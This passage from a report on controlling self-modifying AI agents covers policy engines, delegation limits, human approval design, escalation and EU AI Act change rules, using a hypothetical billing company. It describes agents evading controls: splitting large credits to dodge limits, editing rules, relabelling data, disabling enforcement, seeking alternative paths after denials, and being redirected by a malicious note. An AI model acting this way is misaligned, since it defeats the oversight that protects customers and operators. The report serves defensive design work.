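Of the actions in the table, an engine that blocks anything above 0.5 would stop only the email in the second row. But it would also stop the agent from emailing the clinic its own invoice, because the clinic is outside the company. A billing company would need a rule that compares the recipient with the tenant whose data the agent has read. The definition allows such a rule because s\* includes the recipient, but the rule depends on an accurate list of each tenant's addresses.

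The sensitivity record also covers only one task. A self-modifying agent could read the invoice lines, save a lesson about Northside Clinic's oncology reminders, and email the supplier in a later task, after the record has reset to 0. Kaptein and colleagues count reading from memory as a step, so the company could prevent this by giving each saved lesson the sensitivity label of its source. That requires the same lineage records as deleting a patient's details.

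When several policies apply to an action, the engine combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₖ)

If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, so the engine could block the action even though no single policy gives it a high score. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent, so a database read that triggers two rules is counted twice. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules, which avoid both problems.

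Under one proposal, a company sets a budget for violations and gets as much useful work as possible within it, since an engine that blocks everything allows no violations but also no useful work. However, the proposal counts each task against the budget by the score of its last step. If the agent sends a doubtful email, which scores 0.4, and then closes the dispute, which scores 0, the task adds nothing to the total. Using the highest score in the task would fix this.

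### Kyvvu's engine, as its makers describe it

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy all work at Kyvvu, and their paper briefly describes the policy engine that the company develops. The engine was still in active development in March 2026, and the description includes no figures from customers.

By this account, the engine works with the agent toolkits LangChain and LangGraph and with Microsoft Copilot Studio. At the start of a task, it rejects any agent that lacks documentation, has changed since it was registered, or is running outside its permitted hours. It then gives a verdict before each step. "Pass" lets the action go ahead. "Steer" pauses the task while the engine gives the agent a hint or asks a person. "Block" ends the task. To save time, the engine keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether anyone has given approval, instead of rereading the whole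 path at each step.

The engine's developers acknowledge that nobody has checked its scores, which express how serious a concern is, against actual violation rates. They also acknowledge that the shared record can lag when many agents run at once, so the engine may miss a violation that involves two of them.

There may be a third weakness. Kaptein and colleagues count an engine as enforcement only if no action can avoid it, which rules out one that the agent calls voluntarily. In their description of Kyvvu, "agents call the engine before each step", so a customer would need to check whether the agent can edit the code that makes that call.

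### Five planes and six ways to interrupt

In Tallam's architecture, the reasoning plane makes each decision based on the agent's plan, delegated authority and actions so far, and four other planes carry it out. The network plane controls which systems the agent can contact, the identity plane issues short-lived credentials, the endpoint plane checks the machine the agent runs on, and the data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve. If a plane that must act before the action can't do so, the action doesn't go ahead.

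The reasoning plane has six ways to interrupt an agent. The examples here are from the billing company:

| Interruption | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a question is settled | Wait while the engine rechecks the agent's authority |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a higher authority | Ask finance about a $600 credit |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Remove outside email after the agent reads health data |
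| Modify | Rewrites the action before it runs | Replace a patient's name with a code |
| Defer | Waits for a stated condition, up to a deadline | Hold a reminder until today's bank transfers are in |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state and compensates for what followed | Restore a cancelled subscription |

None of these is a plain refusal. Tallam treats refusal as a pause that never ends. This keeps the theory simple but could leave an operator unsure whether the agent is waiting or has been refused.

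Unlike a path score, Narrow removes the agent's permission to email anyone outside once it has read the clinic's lines, so the later attempt to email the supplier fails however the agent words it. The drawback is that the agent also can't send its next invoice until a new session starts.

Tallam also sets limits on delegation. Let Kᵢ be the permissions of the i-th party in a chain, starting with the person who made the request, and let τᵢ be the time at which a permission expires. Each handover must satisfy

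Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ and τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

and the last agent in the chain can use only the permissions that everyone in it holds and that haven't expired:

K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

For example, suppose a finance clerk is allowed to read invoices, issue credits and change prices. She lets the billing agent read invoices and issue credits until 6 p.m. The billing agent has a helper agent summarise a dispute and gives it permission only to read invoices, until 3 p.m. If a malicious note in the dispute causes the helper to try to issue a credit, the engine blocks it because the helper never had that permission.

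The chain records each party's permissions at handover. If the clerk loses the right to issue credits at noon, the billing agent still has it until 6 p.m. The record also has no field for the agent's version, so an agent that rewrites its instructions at noon keeps the permissions the clerk gave its earlier version. Short expiry times limit both problems.

Tallam makes four correctness claims:

- No plane can authorise an action alone, and every action carries evidence of the decision and of how each plane carried it out.
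- The engine is present at every observable point in the agent's work.
- No agent can use a permission that is missing anywhere in its chain.
- The records are sufficient to establish who acted, under what authority, on what, and with what result.

Tallam argues for these claims from the design and doesn't formally prove them. The second claim depends heavily on the software that runs the agent. She identifies seven points where an engine could intervene, from when the agent forms a plan to when the log is sealed. All current agent software lets an engine intervene just before a tool call, but little of it does when the agent forms a plan, which she considers the most valuable point. The list has no separate point for saving a new rule, so a company would have to make the agent, and any background process that writes rules, save them through a tool call.

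### A certificate for each action

A company with several agent products has a further problem, because the same action can be a typed command in one product and a tool call in another. Each product also has its own log and its own meaning of "approved". Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a common record, called a certificate, that follows each important action through five checkpoints:

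1. Before the action, the engine decides whether to allow it, block it, simulate it first or ask for approval.
2. It opens a certificate for the action.
3. It records what the agent assumed, for instance that an invoice was still unpaid.
4. If the rules require it, the action waits for approval.
5. The engine records the outcome and the evidence.

The "proof" is a record that software can replay and check for alterations. It doesn't prove mathematically that the action was safe.

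Two features of the certificate are useful even without the rest. First, it records where the action sends data, including whether the destination is public and whether the account belongs to the company or to an individual. In the PixelLeak case, that would have distinguished an upload to a public repository from one to a private repository. Second, it records whether an approval could have stopped the action. Some products report an action only after it has happened, and Wang marks approvals in those products as "observe only".

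Kaptein and colleagues focus on what the agent did earlier, Tallam also considers who gave it the authority, and Wang focuses on describing individual actions in the same way everywhere. Wang's certificate has a field for sensitive content, so it could help catch the email to the supplier, but only if other software had recognised the content as sensitive. That is hard once the agent has summarised the content in its own words.

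### What the tests measured

| Design | Basis | Average time per decision | Harm blocked | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path policies | Argument only | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Five planes | Argument, plus tests of the decision software with a simulated agent | 5 to 15 microseconds | No figure | No figure |
| Proof-Carrying Agent Actions | Replay of 96 test cases | 0.35 milliseconds | All severe cases in the test | None in the test |

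Tallam measured the time with 32 rules and chains of 1 to 16 parties. A chain of one took 11.0 microseconds and a chain of four took only 4.9, even though the longer chain involves more work, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. They also leave out the slowest parts, which Tallam simulated. She estimates that issuing a credential takes tens of milliseconds and that checking data record by record can take seconds.

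Her other tests checked that the software follows its own rules. It calculated the right permissions for all 5,000 random chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the giver didn't have. She also deleted one record from a hash-chained log in each of 2,000 trials. Checking the hash chain alone detected 88.2 per cent of the deletions and missed those at the end of the log, where no later record refers back to the missing one. Checking it against a separately certified copy of the latest hash detected them all, which supports the earlier advice to keep such a copy elsewhere.

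Wang's test used 24 scenarios, each replayed on four types of agent software. The engine gave the right verdict every time, while a fixed set of rules did so 58.3 per cent of the time. Those rules also caught every severe case, but 60 per cent of the actions they blocked should have received a milder verdict. The engine blocked 25 per cent of the actions and sent 29.2 per cent for review. These shares match the mix of cases in the benchmark, so a company can't use them to estimate how many approvals it would face.

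Wang built both the engine and the benchmark, and withholds the scenarios and thresholds, so nobody else can check the perfect score. A more informative result is that, in the same test, the engine's accuracy fell to 87.5 per cent without the details about where an action sends data.

Tallam's only evidence on how much such limits reduce useful work comes from a different system, CaMeL, which prevents untrusted text from redirecting an agent's data. Agents completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it.

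Before enforcing a rule, a company can measure how often it would needlessly interrupt work. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a mode that records verdicts without acting on them. If a rule would have wrongly held 1 per cent of the 20,000 monthly invoices, the log would show 200 needless interruptions, and staff could correct the rule before any customer noticed.

### Keeping the engine out of the agent's reach

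Interception holds only where the agent cannot act outside the governed environment. With a self-modifying agent, the company must also make sure that the agent can't change the environment's controls. Moving the engine's program elsewhere isn't enough, because the agent could weaken it through several other things:

- Rules: the agent could raise its credit limit from $500 to $5,000.
- Labels and running totals: if the agent relabelled health data as ordinary, every later email would get a lower score.
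- Credentials: an agent that holds the billing system's password has no need of the engine.
- Settings: the agent could switch the engine to the mode that only records verdicts.

The engine also needs to fail safely. Kaptein and colleagues say that a company with regulatory duties should block all agent actions if the engine stops working. The billing company would then need a backup engine, because a crash on invoice day would otherwise stop the invoices.

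An agent can learn from the engine's decisions even if it can't change the engine. After the engine holds the $300 credit, the agent might save the rule "Issue large credits in parts, in separate tasks." An admission gate that measures delays and customer satisfaction could accept this rule because it improves both. Kaptein and colleagues consider deliberate evasion unlikely with current agents, partly because these agents don't keep a representation of themselves from one task to the next. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that saves lessons from the engine's refusals. The company can count credits per customer across all tasks and keep the engine's scores out of the agent's feedback.

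A company can also tie permissions to a particular version of the agent. In the design by Kaptein and colleagues, the engine stores a hash of the agent's definition when the company registers it, and checks the current definition against that hash at the start of each task. If the billing agent saves a rule overnight, the hashes no longer match, and the engine won't start any task until somebody registers the new version. That could stop billing every time the agent learns something. Letting the agent register itself would make the check worthless, so it makes sense for the admission gate to register each version it accepts. Because the check runs only at the start of a task, it still misses any change the agent makes during the task.

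*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes limiting the changes themselves. A specification outside the agents lists the parts of an application, what each may do, and how the parts and their permissions may change while the application runs. Separate control software enforces the specification. The billing company's specification might allow the agent to add tools that read invoices, but not tools that move money. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype to demonstrate selected parts of the design.

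### Permissions for self-written tools

Normally, a script that an agent writes and runs has all the agent's permissions. A script for matching payments could therefore issue credits, even if no one intended it to. Before the agent first uses a new script, the company needs to decide what the script may do.

Two of the designs contain parts of a solution. Kaptein and colleagues treat an added tool as a change that requires a new registration, and Tallam's limits on delegation would fit a script if the company treats it as another party in the chain. A procedure that combines them could work like this:

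1. The agent saves the script in a holding area, where it has no permissions at all.
2. The agent lists the permissions that the script needs.
3. Software outside the agent grants only those that are on the list, that the agent itself holds, and that the company allows for self-written tools.
4. The engine stores a hash of the script, so any edit sends it back to the first step.
5. Whenever the script runs, each call it makes goes through the engine.

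Neither paper tests such a procedure. It might let the payment script from the previous section read open invoices and bank transfers and mark invoices as paid. If the company doesn't let self-written tools send email, the agent would have to send receipts through the ordinary email tool, where the engine could detect a receipt that lists another tenant's purchases. The script could still mark the wrong invoice as paid, because permissions limit what a tool may do but don't ensure that it does it correctly.

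The fifth step is the hardest. An engine that checks one step at a time treats running a script as a single action, even if the script repeats 200 card charges. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest a sandbox that reports each call separately. The billing company could get much of the benefit by blocking scripts from calling the payment service directly. Each of the 200 charges would then need its own request to the payment tool, and the engine could stop them after the first few.

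## When the agent must stop and a person must approve

When the policy engine holds the billing agent's $300 credit for approval and a finance clerk approves it, one clinic gets $300. Suppose the agent instead asks to save the rule "Waive the late fee when a payment arrives within three days of the due date." The clerk clicks the same button, but the approval covers every later use of the rule, and the agent waives 600 fees in the first month.

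OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. An "always allow" approval doesn't expire when the session ends, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it silently widens what the system trusts.

### What the reviewer needs to see

| | Approving the $300 credit | Approving the late-fee rule |
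|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | Credits on this invoice rise from $300 to $600 | The new line beside the old text, and any script made from it |
| Cause | The clinic's dispute and the evidence for it | 12 waivers by staff, all for slow bank transfers |
| Test result | A dry run with the resulting balance | Past cases that the rule fixes and past cases that it spoils |
| Affected data | One invoice, with health details | About 600 payments a month, across all tenants |
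| Way back | Reverse the credit | Disable the rule and reinstate every fee that carries its identifier |

A reviewer who had seen the right-hand column would probably have rejected the rule in March, because 12 waivers that all had the same specific cause are weak evidence for a policy covering 600 payments.

Many approval prompts give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found 31 involving prompts that showed commands but not what they would do to the files. Approving the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code is in that script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, most prompts show a raw command on a single line, and detailed before-and-after comparisons come mainly with file edits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show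 how recoverable an action is.

A reviewer can easily compare a new rule in an instruction file with the old text, but a line that looks harmless, such as the rounding rule, can change thousands of invoices. The admission gate should therefore also list the invoices that would change, starting with the largest differences.

It's also unwise to let the agent argue for its own request. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A plausible explanation can sway a human reviewer too, so the gate or the policy engine should assemble the evidence rather than the agent.

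Agents may also ask for help badly. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared two set-ups for coding agents over 510 pairs of runs. Agents made 57 escalations backed by evidence in one set-up and 191 in the other. None of the 57 also contained a complete and accurate request, compared with 108 of the 191.

The reviewer needs all of this before the action runs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an approval request made only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

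### Triggers for escalation

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a checkpoint when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It also wants companies to assign an explicit level of oversight to payments, deletions, credentials and permission changes. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block some of the same things, including attempts to disable logging or edit the agent's own permissions. For the billing agent, the main candidates compare like this:

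| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effect | Deleting a tenant's only backup | Misses harm spread over many reversible steps |
| Data class | Emailing a clinic's invoice lines | Depends on correct labels and interrupts routine work |
| Money at stake | A credit above $500 | The agent can split a large credit into small ones |
| Missing evidence | The payment service doesn't answer | Somebody must list the evidence that each decision needs |
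| Repeated failure | Three blocked credits in a row | Misses a harmful action that always succeeds |
| Change to permissions or evaluators | A new credit limit, or an edited test | Misses indirect routes, such as a function that the test calls |

The last trigger, a change to permissions or tests, should apply whatever the amount, because such a change can disable the other five. Repeated failure works best as a backstop. The script that charged customers twice would never have set off that trigger, because every invoice ended with a confirmed payment. In auto mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

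The data-class trigger can be too sensitive. In one example from *DiscernBench* (2026), the system escalated a librarian's routine, authorised request that had a security-related purpose. Two of three specialist agents found nothing wrong, but the third recommended higher review because of the topic. A billing agent that escalated every invoice mentioning oncology would create the same problem for clinics.

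Ordinary code can check most of these triggers, which is safer than leaving the decision to a model. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a fraud-detection agent under a rule that sent certain doubtful cases to a person. The rule sent two of the 60 cases, and the agent had got both wrong. But the agent had also got 19 of the other 58 wrong, and nobody reviewed those. The researchers wrote the rule after examining the same 60 cases, so it might do worse on new ones.

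*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that escalating hard cases, the usual remedy for an unreliable automated judge, works only if something can reliably recognise them. Four models agreed almost perfectly on clear examples, such as whether a program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but escalation matters most for unclear ones.

### Deciding without evidence

A model can nearly always produce an answer, even when the facts it needs are missing. Akhtyamov's CACE-Bench measures how often models answer without those facts in simulated credit checks for seven Latin American jurisdictions. Each case needs several kinds of evidence from outside providers, who may not respond. If the evidence for the compliance decision is incomplete, the correct outcome is to escalate.

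That was the case for 3,582 of the 23,000 applications. A pipeline that didn't check whether the providers had answered still decided 55.1 per cent of them, or almost 2,000. Adding a layer that looks for errors and corrects them reduced the share to 6.5 per cent.

The 6.5 per cent figure depends on success rates that Akhtyamov assumed for the layer, so it doesn't measure how a working safeguard performs. In the simulation, the layer has an 85 per cent chance of detecting each first-pass error and a 92 per cent chance of correcting a detected error, which together remove 78 per cent of errors. False alarms fell by almost exactly that proportion, from 22.5 to 5.0 per cent, and so did missed flags, from 15.3 to 3.5 per cent. The 55.1 per cent figure comes from a simulated pipeline designed to ignore missing sources, so it isn't an estimate for real agents either.

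Before a billing agent repeats a charge, the payment tool can require a definite answer about whether the first attempt succeeded, and hold the new charge if there is none. The agent should not be able to change the list of required evidence. Otherwise, it could save the rule "If the payment service is slow, assume the charge failed" and stop treating the answer as missing.

### When a review pays for itself

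As an illustration, a review is worth its cost if

p × d × L > c

Human review is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose an action or self-change has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing harm, the reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of catching a harmful one, and the review takes 15 minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour, which costs $15. If the possible loss is $200,000, the review saves $600 on average and is worthwhile, but if the possible loss is only $500, it saves less than it costs, at $1.50.

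A $500 credit can go through without review, but a rule that would issue 400 such credits before anyone checks puts $200,000 at risk. A company that applies the same dollar threshold to single actions and to changes an agent makes to itself will miss rules like this.

p is the hardest number to estimate, especially after a self-change, because the agent's track record comes from its earlier version. To be 95 per cent confident that a new rule goes wrong in fewer than 1 in 200 uses, the company would need 598 consecutive uses without an error. Staff would have to check each one, because customers seldom report undercharges. Replaying old cases helps, but it tests the rule only in situations that those cases contain.

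It may be easier to turn the formula around and ask how large p would have to be:

p > c / (d × L)

If a human review costs $25, it is worth the money for a potential $200,000 loss when the chance of harm is above 1 in 8,000. Hardly anyone could claim that a rule the agent wrote the night before is safer than that. For a potential $500 loss, the threshold is 1 in 20.

The formula leaves out harm that can't be measured in money, such as the exposure of a patient's diagnosis, and the law may require human oversight regardless of the formula's result. The formula also treats d as a constant, which the evidence on reviewers contradicts.

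### How often reviewers catch the problem

Users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's article on building auto mode, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are for harmless commands. In a more informative experiment, reported in the later article, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and each received one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

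Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That looks like approval fatigue, though testers who click fast may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, so a clerk responsible for real money might refuse more of the dangerous commands.

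Even careful reviewers seem to approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70 against 43 per cent), so warnings alone probably won't help. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without close review. These self-reported results don't establish a cause, but they are consistent with the case for showing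 reviewers the exact changes.

Taking more time doesn't guarantee a useful check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error the visible tests didn't detect. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors (39 per cent). For 34 of the 43 errors they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

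In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. One task involved billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes that error, because the balance should be zero. A few test cases like that would help a reviewer of the billing agent's rules more than a reminder to be careful.

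These results can replace the assumed 60 per cent in the formula, with p still at 0.5 per cent and c at $15:

| Value of d | Smallest loss that justifies a review |
|---|---|
| 60% (the illustration) | $5,000 |
| 39% (programmers with hidden errors) | $7,600 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | $17,600 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | $60,000 |

Clicking a prompt takes about ten seconds, not 15 minutes, and costs 17 cents. At that price, even a reviewer who catches 5 per cent of problems would seem worthwhile for a loss of about $670. But the 17 cents doesn't include the harm that every unnecessary prompt can do to the next review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource and finds that too many escalations can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

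A company can measure its own d with Anthropic's method of occasionally planting a bad request that does nothing if somebody approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends recording how often people approve without opening the evidence, and recalibrating the review process after material changes to the agent, which may happen every week if the agent modifies itself.

### The case for fewer approvals

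Anthropic and OpenAI both want agents to ask users for approval less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Codex in which a separate agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user without this review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7, and only 3 ended with a question to the user. In synthetic tests, it stopped 90.3 per cent of actions in which Codex overstepped its task.

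Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the protection altogether. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need. They conclude that companies should keep human oversight and support it with deliberate pauses, rotation and training.

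Waiting for a person can also cause errors. In Akhtyamov's simulated credit check, an engineer repaired the check 2,000 alerts after a rule change. When the change was a new ownership threshold of moderate size, this delay led to 295 more errors than an immediate correct update, compared with 82 more for the agent with a gate. However, the 2,000-alert delay was an assumption, and in the hardest version of the simulation the engineer made fewer errors than the agent (408 against 500).

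The automated reviewers can also miss actions they should block. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead their reviewing agent, which also does not check actions inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

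The argument for fewer prompts is also based mostly on how people respond to single commands. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it's dangerous, but they do seem to read it. A proposed billing rule is more like a plan than like a shell command. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of oversight with 48 participants. When people supervised agents through plans, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. Approving rules in advance therefore doesn't replace limits at runtime.

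### The case for approving every self-change

Reviewing a rule once can prevent hundreds of bad actions, and agents normally change themselves much less often than they act. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 20,000 monthly invoices would take 5,000 hours, while reviewing ten new rules would take two and a half hours. Some direct evidence also supports mandatory approval, since OpenClaw's approval queue held back all 40 attacks that Hermes saved.

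Some agents, such as Hermes, save changes so often that a person who had to approve every edit would soon approve them without reading. An admission gate can reduce the number of edits that person must review. In Akhtyamov's experiment, at most four changes per run passed the gate, and only those would have needed a person's approval.

A reviewer may trust the gate too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. The company can counter this by asking the reviewer to judge something the gate can't test. A replay can show that the late-fee rule waives 600 fees without errors, but only the finance department can say whether the company wants to waive them.

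It's safer to decide which changes need a person's approval by what they can affect than by how minor they look. Exempting changes that look minor would save more time, but it would have exempted the rounding rule. The billing company could let the gate alone approve notes on writing style if the software loads them only when the agent drafts text, never when it calculates amounts. A person would approve every other self-change that passes the gate. The company could then require fewer approvals of individual actions, which people review badly.

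### When nobody answers

Tallam describes an Escalate interruption, in which the agent stays suspended until the approver responds. Besides saying yes or no, the approver can, for instance, let the agent continue with fewer permissions. The company has to decide what happens if the approver is on holiday.

The safe default is to refuse a request if no one approves it by a deadline. When Claude Code runs in auto mode with no user to ask, it ends the process once it reaches the limit on blocked actions. If silence counted as approval, a self-modifying agent could learn that requests always succeed when reviewers are away, such as at 2:00 a.m.

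Refusing a self-change usually does little harm because the old rule stays in force, but refusing an action can hold up a whole invoice run, so urgent requests need a backup approver. The log should record a timeout as "nobody answered", or the agent may treat it as a judgement on the proposal.

Approvals should also expire. If the clerk approves a credit on Friday and the agent issues it on Monday, a colleague may already have credited the customer. The engine can tie each approval to the exact request and the facts that justified it, and require a new approval if either changes. For a self-change, it can store a hash of the approved text to detect later edits.

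According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. When the clerk refuses a credit, the refusal should therefore also cover an equivalent discount.

### Two approvers

If each of two reviewers catches 60 per cent of harmful changes independently, together they catch

1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent

The second reviewer raises the catch rate by 24 percentage points for another $15, which is worth paying if the possible loss exceeds $12,500. If each reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent, as the testers did, two would catch only 25 per cent, so adding a second careless reviewer does not make up for the lack of a careful one.

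The calculation is optimistic because two people who read the same misleading summary tend to make the same mistake. Each may also assume that the other has checked. It would be better if a finance manager judged the policy and an engineer judged the test, with neither seeing the other's answer first. At the billing company, this makes most sense for changes to permissions, tests or the gate itself, which should be rare.

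The approval requirement needs an exception for emergencies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a bypass with a named owner, a reason, a defined scope and a required follow-up. The agent should never be able to use this bypass.

### Halting the agent and restoring its freedom

Anyone on duty at the billing company should be able to halt the agent, even though a mistaken halt may delay some invoices. Only a named owner should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart could repeat the original harm.

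Staff need one control that stops the agent's current conversation, revokes its credentials, and stops its saved scripts and scheduled jobs. If the agent was halfway through moving a customer to a new plan, someone must finish the move or reverse the effects of the completed steps. Halting the agent wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds, but it could have limited six months of duplicate charges to one month.

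After an incident, the company can reduce the agent's autonomy without switching it off. It could define four levels:

1. The agent only reads data.
2. The agent proposes actions, and staff carry them out.
3. The agent acts after approval.
4. The agent acts alone within set limits.

After the duplicate charges, the company might lower payments to level 2 while keeping ordinary reminders at level 4. It should also freeze the agent's changes to itself, to preserve the faulty rule as evidence and keep the agent from learning from the refunds.

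Software should enforce the lower level, because staff may not stay alert for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Before restoring level 4, the owner should confirm that engineers have fixed the cause and added the incident to the gate's test cases. The agent also needs a new track record. One monthly billing run would easily supply 598 checked charges, but credits above $500 might take years to reach that number. The company may reasonably decide never to let the agent issue those credits alone.

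## What regulators require when a system changes itself

The billing company can decide for itself when its agent may issue credits alone. A bank, drug factory or medical device maker has less freedom because regulators expect it to control changes in a particular way. The usual procedure assumes a named version of the system, an owner who answers for it, a test result for that version, and approval from someone authorized to give it.

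An admission gate can store each version of a self-modifying agent with its test result, and a company can name an owner for whatever the agent becomes. Akhtyamov's argument that continuous self-modification eliminates the version, the owner, the test and the approval is therefore a little too strong. The approval is harder to keep because it applies to one version. If validation takes six weeks and the agent saves one new rule a week, then by the time the validators sign, the agent will have six rules that weren't in the version they tested.

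The company could freeze the agent, have a person approve each change, or get a range of changes approved in advance. The EU's draft rules for drug factories require a frozen model in critical work. The payment card industry's rules require approval for each change, while the EU's AI Act and US medical device law allow a range of changes to be approved in advance.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess whether a person can repay a loan. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a documented check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, logging and human oversight. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name.

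Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

For systems that continue to learn in use, a change to the system and its performance isn't substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to be detailed and to include the technical means of keeping the system compliant. The Act refers to changes to the system, not only to the model, so a new line in an instruction file can count as a change.

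Three other articles matter for an agent that modifies itself:

- Logging (Article 12): the system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. An agent that overwrites its old rules without a trace would have trouble meeting this. Providers and users must normally keep the logs for at least six months, which is barely long enough for a fault like the billing company's duplicate charges.
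- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, override its output and stop it. Nothing in the article requires them to approve each self-change. But if the agent changes every week, their understanding of it soon goes out of date.
- Feedback loops (Article 15): developers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased output influences later input. The late-fee rule has this fault, since the agent took its own 600 waivers as evidence of company policy.

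The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed that year, delayed them until 2 December 2027, as Akhtyamov notes. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

### A new threshold and a new rule

Akhtyamov's simulated lender can illustrate both sides of the line. Its compliance check flags people who own at least 25 per cent of a company and have a suspicious name match. It's debatable whether a check on a company's owners evaluates creditworthiness, so we assume here that the check is part of a larger system that does.

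Suppose the technical documentation allows the agent to set the ownership threshold between 15 and 50 per cent, provided that each change passes the gate and the check misses no more than 3 per cent of the people it should flag. The regulator raises the threshold to 40 per cent. The agent proposes the same change, the gate tests it on stored cases relabelled under the new rule, and the log records the result. In the simulation, gated changes of this kind cut false alarms from 28.0 to 1.9 per cent, while missed flags stayed at 1.9 per cent. Because the provider foresaw the change and its effect, the change needs no new conformity assessment.

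An edit could keep the threshold inside the range and still lose its exemption. If changing the threshold to 45 per cent made the check miss 10 per cent of the people it should flag, the system's performance would be outside what the provider had determined in advance.

For the second case, suppose the regulator decides that ownership should be multiplied along the whole chain of companies. If a person owns 40 per cent of a holding company that owns half of the borrower, the effective stake is 20 per cent:

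0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

The old check uses only the first link, so it would flag this person, while the new rule would not. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because two people may have the same first link of 40 per cent while the rest of the chain reduces one person's stake to 20 per cent and leaves the other's at 40. When Akhtyamov allowed only edits to the threshold and to the types of match that count, the gate rejected all 1,890 proposals, so false alarms at medium severity stayed at 27.4 per cent. They fell to 2.0 per cent once the agent could replace the whole calculation.

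If the documentation doesn't mention that replacement, the exemption doesn't cover it. The replacement isn't automatically a substantial modification, because the provider must first decide whether it affects compliance. In this case, it changes whom the system flags, and the accuracy tests in the original assessment were for a different calculation. A cautious provider would reassess the system, and the old check would keep raising false alarms until the reassessment was finished.

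Akhtyamov's agent avoided this delay because its library of replacements already contained the right calculation. A provider can prepare this way only for rules it has anticipated.
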